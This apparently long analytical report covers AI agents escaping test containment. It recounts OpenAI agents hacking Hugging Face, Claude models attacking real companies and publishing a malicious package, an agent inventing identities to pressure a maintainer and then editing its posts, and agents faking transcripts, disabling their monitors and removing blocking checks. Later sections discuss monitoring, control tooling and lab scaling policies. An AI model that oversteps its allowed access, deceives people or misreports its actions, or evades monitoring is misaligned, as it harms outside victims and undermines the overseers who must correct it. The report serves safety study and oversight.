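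OpenAI restricted the investigation to a short period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training or how well the safeguards worked. The three researchers spent six days at the company and had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several of its errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. This casts more doubt on their account of motives than on their figure for the size of the message board, which they could measure from a direct copy.

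### Which protections were missing or failed

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have stopped the exercises and the test would have measured the classifiers instead of the model's skill. OpenAI describes the agents as running with reduced safeguards, but neither model was a "helpful-only" version, which developers make by leaving out or removing a model's training to refuse. Both models still had refusal training, but it evidently didn't stop the attack.

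The agents also lacked the instructions about staying within bounds that OpenAI includes in its products. In a later experiment, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product, and found that the tendency to compromise outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI designed the experiment after the breach, but it suggests that the original evaluation lacked an easily added layer of defense.

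The news site Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behavior were not running on these evaluations. When the company later replayed the agents' recorded behavior with its current monitors, they raised an alert more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. No outsider has published a check of that result. The test was also easy, because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring in response to this incident.

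The other weakness was that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. Ordinary security tools had raised alerts on June 27 and July 5 without the help of a misalignment monitor. The leaders handling the July outage lacked important information from the team that had seen agents using a message board in May. An earlier alarm would have helped only if responders had understood it as a reason to stop the tests.

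Once the other layers were gone, only containment was left. OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet and, in these tests, from each other. But many of the isolated environments used the same internal service, and its weaknesses let agents defeat both kinds of isolation, making this a common-cause failure. After the July rebuild, the new containment held for about a day once testing resumed.

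Training had weakened the last protection, the model's own restraint. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to access. Training sometimes rewarded this probing because it helped the agents finish a task. Serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents also increased during the run. The model had thus practiced the main behaviors involved in the breach before the test began, though the full sequence may have been, as OpenAI says, a rare combination of events.

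### What a dangerous test requires

In the earlier example, three independent layers each let through one attempt in ten, so together they let through one in 1,000. If the layers are refusals, monitoring and containment, and testers do without the first two, containment alone lets through one in ten. To make up for the missing layers, it would have to let through only one in 1,000.

The number of agents makes this harder. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If each of 10,000 agents had an independent chance of one in 100,000 of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is

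1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or 9.5%. To keep it at 1%, each agent's chance would have to be about one in a million. The message board made things worse, because an agent that found a way out could tell all the others.

Testers can measure a dangerous skill without removing every protection. To learn how well a model can hack, they have to turn off any classifier that blocks hacking. But they can keep a monitor that watches for attacks on outside systems, because an agent solving the exercise as intended would never set it off. They can also keep staff with clear authority to stop a run. The purpose of OpenAI's test therefore explains why it ran without classifiers, but not why it lacked monitors.

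Deciding whether to allow internet access is harder. A human attacker would have it, so a model tested without it may look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. But a tester who allows it gives up some containment and needs to watch the run more closely. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI has since tightened network isolation for its research.

Testers can also give agents less reason to break out. They can remove exercises that have no solution, limit how long an agent keeps trying, and let it report that a task is impossible. These changes would probably make the measurement more accurate too. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises can't be solved through the specified flaw, yet OpenAI's models failed every attempt on only 22%. If that estimate is right, some models must have got flags in other ways, and a grader that accepts those flags overstates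 the skill it is meant to measure.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts for similar cases and announced three on July 30. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff later found while gathering material for METR, and that set contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic says it missed the set because it wanted to disclose quickly and so left the search to an AI agent.

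All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise had a fictional target, and Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access. A setup mistake had left the internet open each time, so Claude could reach real systems without defeating any isolation. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
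|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a leaked login to enter a company's database | Called the internet a simulation and explained away evidence against this |
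| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then broke into unrelated systems nearby | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a copy, and stopped on recognizing a real company |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the company took this at face value. After a longer study, Anthropic concluded that it had trusted the models' stated beliefs too much, and it criticized their conduct much more strongly than it had in July.

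The most serious evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of information from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had described only about 1% of it that way. So the model could recognize signs of real systems but rarely did while working on the task.

Anthropic also reran parts of the transcript with changes. When it added stronger signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it still targeted systems outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when it was explicitly told that the system was live on the public internet.

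A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. A rule given at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

Without the misconfiguration, the same behavior would have stayed inside the exercise and harmed nobody. The instructions also gave Claude wrong information about the internet and didn't specify which systems were in scope, so some confusion was reasonable at first. But the setup can't explain why Mythos 5 kept going as evidence accumulated, or why the models reacted differently. When Anthropic added hints that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The internal research model stopped on its own, but did so in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point.

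Anthropic also changed the research model's instructions to say that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In reruns from the moment its target disappeared, the model always quit within four turns. In reruns from the later point where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. Permission to quit seems to help most before an agent has put effort into another plan.

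Anthropic tested which of its other layers would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all of them. New monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact caught two but missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model's bad reasoning about a simulation had overcome its own restraint, and it also caused the monitor to fail. A monitor that judged only the model's actions might have done better.

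Anthropic then widened its search for more cases to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. If the search caught only half of such cases, it would have had about a 6% chance of finding all four, so it probably catches more than half. But Anthropic designed the search after seeing these incidents, and it may be worse at finding cases of a different kind.

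### The UK institute's 122 runs

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, a similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It was testing seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' hacking classifiers off and internet access open so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs between July 25 and 28.

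Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and exceeded its limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other models did not exceed their limits in any of their 44 runs. The difference is large, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts, files and offers of help on the public site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that this was the clearest example AISI had seen of an agent behaving in a sustained and possibly deceptive way toward a real person without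 specific instructions to deceive.

The maintainer, who had no part in the test, refused the code that the test's own safeguards should have stopped, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security staff noticed the activity on July 28, three days after it began, when an agent sent data through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. As at OpenAI, the alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation.

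No agent at AISI broke out of its isolated machine or tried to. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Mistakes in the instructions also led some agents to think their exercise had no permitted solution. Those mistakes don't fully explain the misbehavior, since it also occurred in some runs where agents had everything they needed.

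Nobody had told the agents not to contact real people or attack outside systems. AISI says it had not been clear that aligned models needed such an instruction. AISI is also unsure how far Mythos 5 understood that the people were real. Anthropic's study of the same model is a reason to be cautious about using what Mythos 5 wrote at the time as evidence of what it understood.

### What the incidents say about ordinary use

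Most users will never create the conditions behind these incidents. The testers asked for hacking, turned off the classifiers that block it, and in many runs gave agents a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The share of test runs that went wrong therefore doesn't show how often agents misbehave for customers.

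The incidents are much better evidence of what the models can do. Barnett and Thiergart noted that a completed task shows the minimum a model can do, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real company that was trying to keep intruders out. Someone using a comparable model without safeguards to cause such a breach deliberately would not need the agents to misunderstand anything.

Some of the underlying habits also appeared in tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, during training, an OpenAI agent that had to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked files, so it tried to get around the block on internet access. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the site had no setting for this, so the agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time. People give agents broken tasks every day, with missing files or tools that don't work, so the pressure that drove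 the agents in ExploitGym also exists in milder forms elsewhere.

Products have protections that the test runs lacked, and OpenAI's experiment with its Codex instructions suggests that these make a large difference. But agents in wide use face a huge number of difficult tasks. If the protections reduced attacks on outside systems from one in 1,000 such tasks to one in 100,000, ten million tasks would still lead to about 100 attacks. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

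Newer models may behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models always wrote that their surroundings were simulated before doing so. This time they were right, so the experiment can't show what they would do on the real internet.

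The line between tests and ordinary use is also less clear inside an AI company. OpenAI writes that its research, including training, often runs without the safeguards in its products, and it describes the ExploitGym runs as routine. Hugging Face encountered an agent running without those safeguards, which a customer of OpenAI might never do.

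## OpenAI's layered safeguards after the breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from research systems that had fewer protections than the company's products. OpenAI spent the following months rebuilding those systems. Its November 18 post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls the result defense in depth and says the breach showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

### Four layers and three stages

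The arrangement has four layers:

- Model alignment makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful.
- Sandboxing limits what the model can reach if it makes the attempt anyway.
- Blocking safeguards stop forbidden actions before they take effect.
- Monitoring alerts people to bad behavior so that they can intervene.

OpenAI relies more on some layers than others, depending on the stage a model has reached. During research, which includes training and testing, the company is least sure of a model's alignment, so it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Frontier models now train without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what each model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and further barriers cut the whole computer cluster off from the internet.

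In the second stage, internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. It may have access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal systems. Tight containment would make such a model useless, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, controls in the surrounding systems and real-time monitoring. It worries most about models getting around restrictions or sending sensitive data to the wrong place. Alignment and system controls remain important in the third stage, when the model goes to outside customers.

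A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards, then judges whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access. OpenAI says an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgments, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is unclear whether every decision gets reviewed this way.

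Anthropic's gate for Claude Opus 4 tied a fixed set of protections to one dangerous ability. OpenAI's review considers the layers together, so it could catch the shared failures that Yang found testers miss when they measure each layer separately. But outsiders will find a judgment about all the layers harder to check than a test score.

OpenAI also tests its containment continuously. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out of their environments or contact agents that the system should keep apart. Because these attackers are similar to the model in training, they are likely to notice the same holes, though similar blind spots are a weakness when models check each other's answers. The attackers could still miss a hole that only a more capable successor would find, and a misaligned attacker might not report everything it found.

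### Safety cases for training

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well, had taught OpenAI's research model some of the habits behind the breach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

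The technical guidelines have three parts. The table draws on The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

| Part | What the developer should do | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Remove tasks that reward cheating, and penalize attempts to exploit the test environment | Reviews of the training data by people and AI agents, analysis of earlier runs, alignment evaluations, stress tests, and measurements of evaluation awareness with thresholds that block progress |
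| Containment | Strengthen the sandboxes, the systems that host them and the outer network boundary | Red-teaming of every service the model could touch, using saved copies of models from frontier training runs |
| Monitoring | Watch live runs, alert on-call staff and pause a dangerous run automatically | A high detection rate for misaligned actions, and activity records that nobody can alter |

Some of these requirements respond directly to the July breach. Agents had faked entries in their own transcripts, which would matter less if investigators also had copies that can't be altered. Agents had also escaped through an internal service that many environments used, so the red team has to attack services like it as well as the sandboxes.

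Under the guidelines, staff should also write down in advance how a run might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should all approve the run. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to approve doesn't rest with one level of management. He also wants an attempt to count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This seems right, because otherwise strong containment could hide a decline in alignment until a model got past it.

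OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of AI capability. Aircraft engineers can use decades of data about the same metal, while AI developers have most of their experience with earlier, weaker models, which may be a poor guide to the next one. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once people use the model. Thezvi thinks that following them fully would greatly improve on current practice but wouldn't make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

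### Monitoring actions and reasoning

Before the breach, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. The company has since extended monitoring to all training, testing and other tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and to most work by somewhat weaker models.

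Like Google DeepMind's second line of defense, the system saves expensive checks for suspicious cases. OpenAI described four steps in October:

1. Small detectors look for worrying patterns in the model's activations. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if this means many false alarms.
2. Another model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had.
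3. Investigating agents can read the full history and run code in a sandbox. One looks for cases that require intervention, while another looks for behavior worth studying.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The network logs are valuable because they don't depend on the agent's account of its own actions. Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation had misled one of Anthropic's monitors, but a log would still have recorded connections to real systems.

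OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the first detectors work on unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the second step. If the detectors always missed some behavior, it would have to occur about 14 times for a 50% chance that at least one instance reached the second step, and 45 times for a 90% chance. The sample can therefore reveal repeated behavior, but it offers little protection against a single serious act.

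In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it watched, though this varied widely between kinds of work. With a fixed amount of computing power, a company monitoring at that rate could do about a sixth less of the monitored work. OpenAI can sustain that reduction, but it gives an advantage to a competitor that skips the monitoring.

Much of the system depends on reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes out its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

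Developers can make models harder to monitor by using the monitoring in training. BGR's *Frontier AI like o3-mini can cheat to achieve goals* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI had an older model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of newer models. The newer models often stated their plans plainly, with phrases such as "Let's hack." But when OpenAI used this monitoring to train them not to cheat, the models learned to hide their intentions.

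Shah and colleagues warned of the same danger when they suggested keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training. Under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders likewise do not see the model's reasoning. They can still penalize cheating that is visible in its actions, which puts no direct pressure on the reasoning.

Staff decisions could still put some pressure on models to hide their plans, because OpenAI uses alerts from its monitors when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a training run. The company might select a model that hides its plans well, even though no grader ever read them.

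OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. Such a test needs cases where the testers already know how the model behaved. For example, they could leave a forbidden shortcut in a programming task, check the files to see whether the model took it, and have a monitor judge the same question from the transcript. They would also have to count false alarms. They could repeat the test with the model's reasoning removed from the transcript to measure how much the reasoning helped the monitor.

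OpenAI says monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Late in 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on AI capability, which a company could exceed only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on how well models can be monitored, so a company would have to pass a test of this one layer before building more capable models.

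The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more capable, and perhaps harder to monitor, without approaching the perplexity limit.

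### The escape of September 20

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case for a September training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved wrong on September 20, when an agent in that run reached the live internet.

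The agent had to identify who wrote a blog post from a set of clues. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and searched a stored copy of the benchmark for the answer. After that failed, it tested its network access, found a gap in the filtering and got an answer from a public chatbot. It then sent the chatbot 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

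As in July, an agent that couldn't finish its task had looked for help outside its environment. OpenAI says its training already penalized this behavior correctly, so the penalty had not been enough to prevent it. The company had also announced in August that it had designed its network so that one compromised job or service could not give access to the internet, but a single gap in the filtering was enough to give the agent access.

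Monitoring worked better. OpenAI's system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run was expected to stop automatically and didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

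About nine tenths of the time between the escape and the shutdown therefore passed after a person had started looking into the incident. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. Staff took five times that long in this case, although the alert may not have had the highest priority.

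The September detection is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the July breach, because the monitors caught a new escape while it was happening. In the replay, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. However, both results come from OpenAI, and the 15-minute figure is from only one case.

OpenAI later found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring had not flagged all of these cases as severely as OpenAI expected. Sometimes an agent's requests had reached outside systems but hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, so it appeared to have failed to get out. The second assumption in the safety case was therefore also too optimistic. In October, agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring during two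 internal coding tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

Detection seems to have improved since the early summer. On June 18, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health portal and opened public and private files. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident 54 days later, on August 11, and told the Australian government on September 10. OpenAI has since begun a review that it expects to last months, and has notified dozens of organizations about agents that got around security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

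### Pausing work and stopping a model

After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It added blocks at two independent points, either of which should prevent the same kind of escape, and searched for other routes to the internet. It decided never to resume training the model involved. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training restarted on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

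This was the second pause in three months. In August, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company later said that pausing had hurt it competitively and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards.

A pause protects people only if staff can find and stop every job it covers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for doing this, which the company presented in November. Each research job has its own identifier. Before a model produces output, the software running it checks with Control Room, which blocks the output if someone has stopped the job. Output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the models stay blocked until it works again.

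With a 35-second limit, carrying out the decision to stop would have added very little to the September delay, although reaching that decision could still have caused most of it. The monitors can also trigger a stop themselves, which would avoid waiting for a person. But a false alarm would then halt legitimate research, so OpenAI has to decide how much confidence to require before a monitor triggers a stop.

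Control Room also makes gaps in coverage less likely. It works through the software that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside it. Anthropic lacked an effective check of this kind when its classifiers skipped the contractors' conversations. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every job in which a model acts as an agent, although in September it was still working out what a good safety case should contain.

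### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI canceled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had escaped. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

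An alignment evaluation therefore worked as a gate. Sandboxing would have been a poor substitute because customers want agents that can use their files and accounts, and customers are less able to correct a model's mistakes when it misreports its actions.

A bad test result may be misleading, because a model that recognizes a test may behave worse than it would in real use. OpenAI's December post *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how a test works respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's belief about the test's purpose partly explains the difference. For instance, a model might ignore a warning because it thinks the test rewards persistence.

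A test can therefore make a model look worse than it is. But models that scored better also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's decision is easier to defend because it had compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, rather than relying on how often a single model misbehaved in a test.

Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The case shows that an alignment test can stop a release, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that ignored its users' limits. Withholding a model that customers preferred would have been stronger evidence. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, and by November 20 its *Combatting adversarial distillation* described the safeguards of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

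OpenAI combines three ways of measuring alignment. One is fixed tests, which check for known problems such as bypassing a refusal, misleading users or carrying out another agent's unauthorized request. These tests make it easy to compare models, but a newer model may detect that a situation is a test where older models did not.

OpenAI also observes its models during training and in use. This covers a wider range of tasks, but different models get different work, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. If another layer of safeguards blocks an action, OpenAI also learns less about how far the model would have gone.

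OpenAI makes comparisons fairer by taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having several models continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the tools' responses, but inconsistencies in them can reveal that the setting is artificial.

In the third method, auditing agents search for misbehavior by repeatedly changing a task and adapting to the model's reactions. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. When existing tests have missed a confirmed problem, OpenAI turns the finding into a fixed test. It can also check whether its monitoring and containment would have stopped the behavior, so one audit can test several layers. OpenAI plans to make these audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

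### Assessments by outsiders

Almost all the evidence that these layers work comes from OpenAI. On November 16, the company signed agreements for four outside organizations to assess its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

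METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

Apollo Research will have six people working inside the company for four months. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims they will test:

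- Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth, which is about monitorability. If a model could plan subversion without leaving signs in its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be much less reassuring. An outside test of the fourth claim could therefore add more than another search through OpenAI's existing alerts.

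Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Thezvi welcomes the four choices but thinks the agreements fall short of that pledge, because evaluators get only the access each evaluation needs.

The terms give Apollo some independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell the assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own independent evidence, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

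## Making developers act on test results

Apollo Research may find that OpenAI's monitors miss some kinds of dangerous planning, but the finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. Turning a measurement into action takes several steps. The owner of a dam, for example, sets a maximum water level and has staff measure the water every day. If the water rises above that level, an engineer has the authority to open the gates and written instructions on how far to open them. A state inspector checks the records, and the state can fine an owner who ignored the limit.

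Rules for AI developers need the same six parts: a threshold, a duty to test, a person who decides, a required response, an outside check and a penalty. A gap in one can make the others useless. Two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool raised an alert about one of OpenAI's test runs, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A better detector would not have helped, because the weak part was the decision.

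### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous skill: biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly adds to an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice create a known biological threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it brings a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

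OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It runs these tests first and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, leaders from across the company who can ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

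OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified them. The halt is a strong requirement, but OpenAI can end it by writing its own standard. Outsiders test a model or its safeguards only if OpenAI thinks this is warranted and finds someone suitable. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

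Anthropic used to tie each threshold to a fixed set of safeguards, as it did for Claude Opus 4. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced most of this with a duty to publish a risk report every three to six months. Staff draft the report, other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its argument is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, have to approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar dangers anyway.

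The two policies differ most on AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a superhuman research agent, or several months of developing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress, so Anthropic would probably reach its threshold earlier. Anthropic doesn't have to halt when it crosses the threshold, but it promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment assessments, stronger red-teaming and a risk report that at least one outside party reviews.

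Anthropic announced in November that it had reached this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and disclosed it in a filing for its planned stock market listing. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company wasn't certain. Barnett and Thiergart recommended this kind of early action.

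Anthropic had already completed one of the promised measures. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on October 6, almost three months early, the company met its goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. However, Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

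Anthropic described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, but version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment.

Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights, for example, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Its reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but wanted to prepare for it.

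In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could dramatically accelerate research. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to continue would be greatest. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks pausing is appropriate, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

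Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was weaker than it seemed. From its second version, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also report the company's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Requiring a stronger response to a test result can therefore weaken the test. Anthropic also had considerable room for judgment. When it decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older threshold for automated research, it wrote that such decisions required more subjective assessments than it liked.

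Anthropic's November announcement gives this argument some support, since the company declared a threshold met without a clear result from any current model. But an honest declaration is less useful if it has few consequences.

Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research organization GovAI, at first disliked the change. They later thought that admitting real constraints was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also valued the new reports, especially because these cover models used only inside the company. They still worried that a report admitting unacceptable risk would attract less attention than a pause, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the reports.

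thezvi replied more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He mainly objects that the policy no longer has a gate before release. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, but "they decide what is a good argument." He also fears that a company with no duty to pause won't keep the practical ability to do so. Even so, he would rather a company openly give up a commitment than quietly break it later.

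This disagreement is partly about what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. Williams and Freund thought it was unlikely to pause anyway, so they see only a small loss. thezvi thought fixed safety levels were meant to bind the company when keeping its word became hard, or at least to make it admit when it hadn't. The objection about the gate seems right either way, because when Anthropic releases a much more capable model, the new policy requires it to publish how the model changes the latest risk analysis, but doesn't require the model to pass a test chosen in advance.

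A company can also keep changing such a policy. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, was the fourth revision in less than five months. Not every revision loosened the rules. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### Scoring twelve companies' promises

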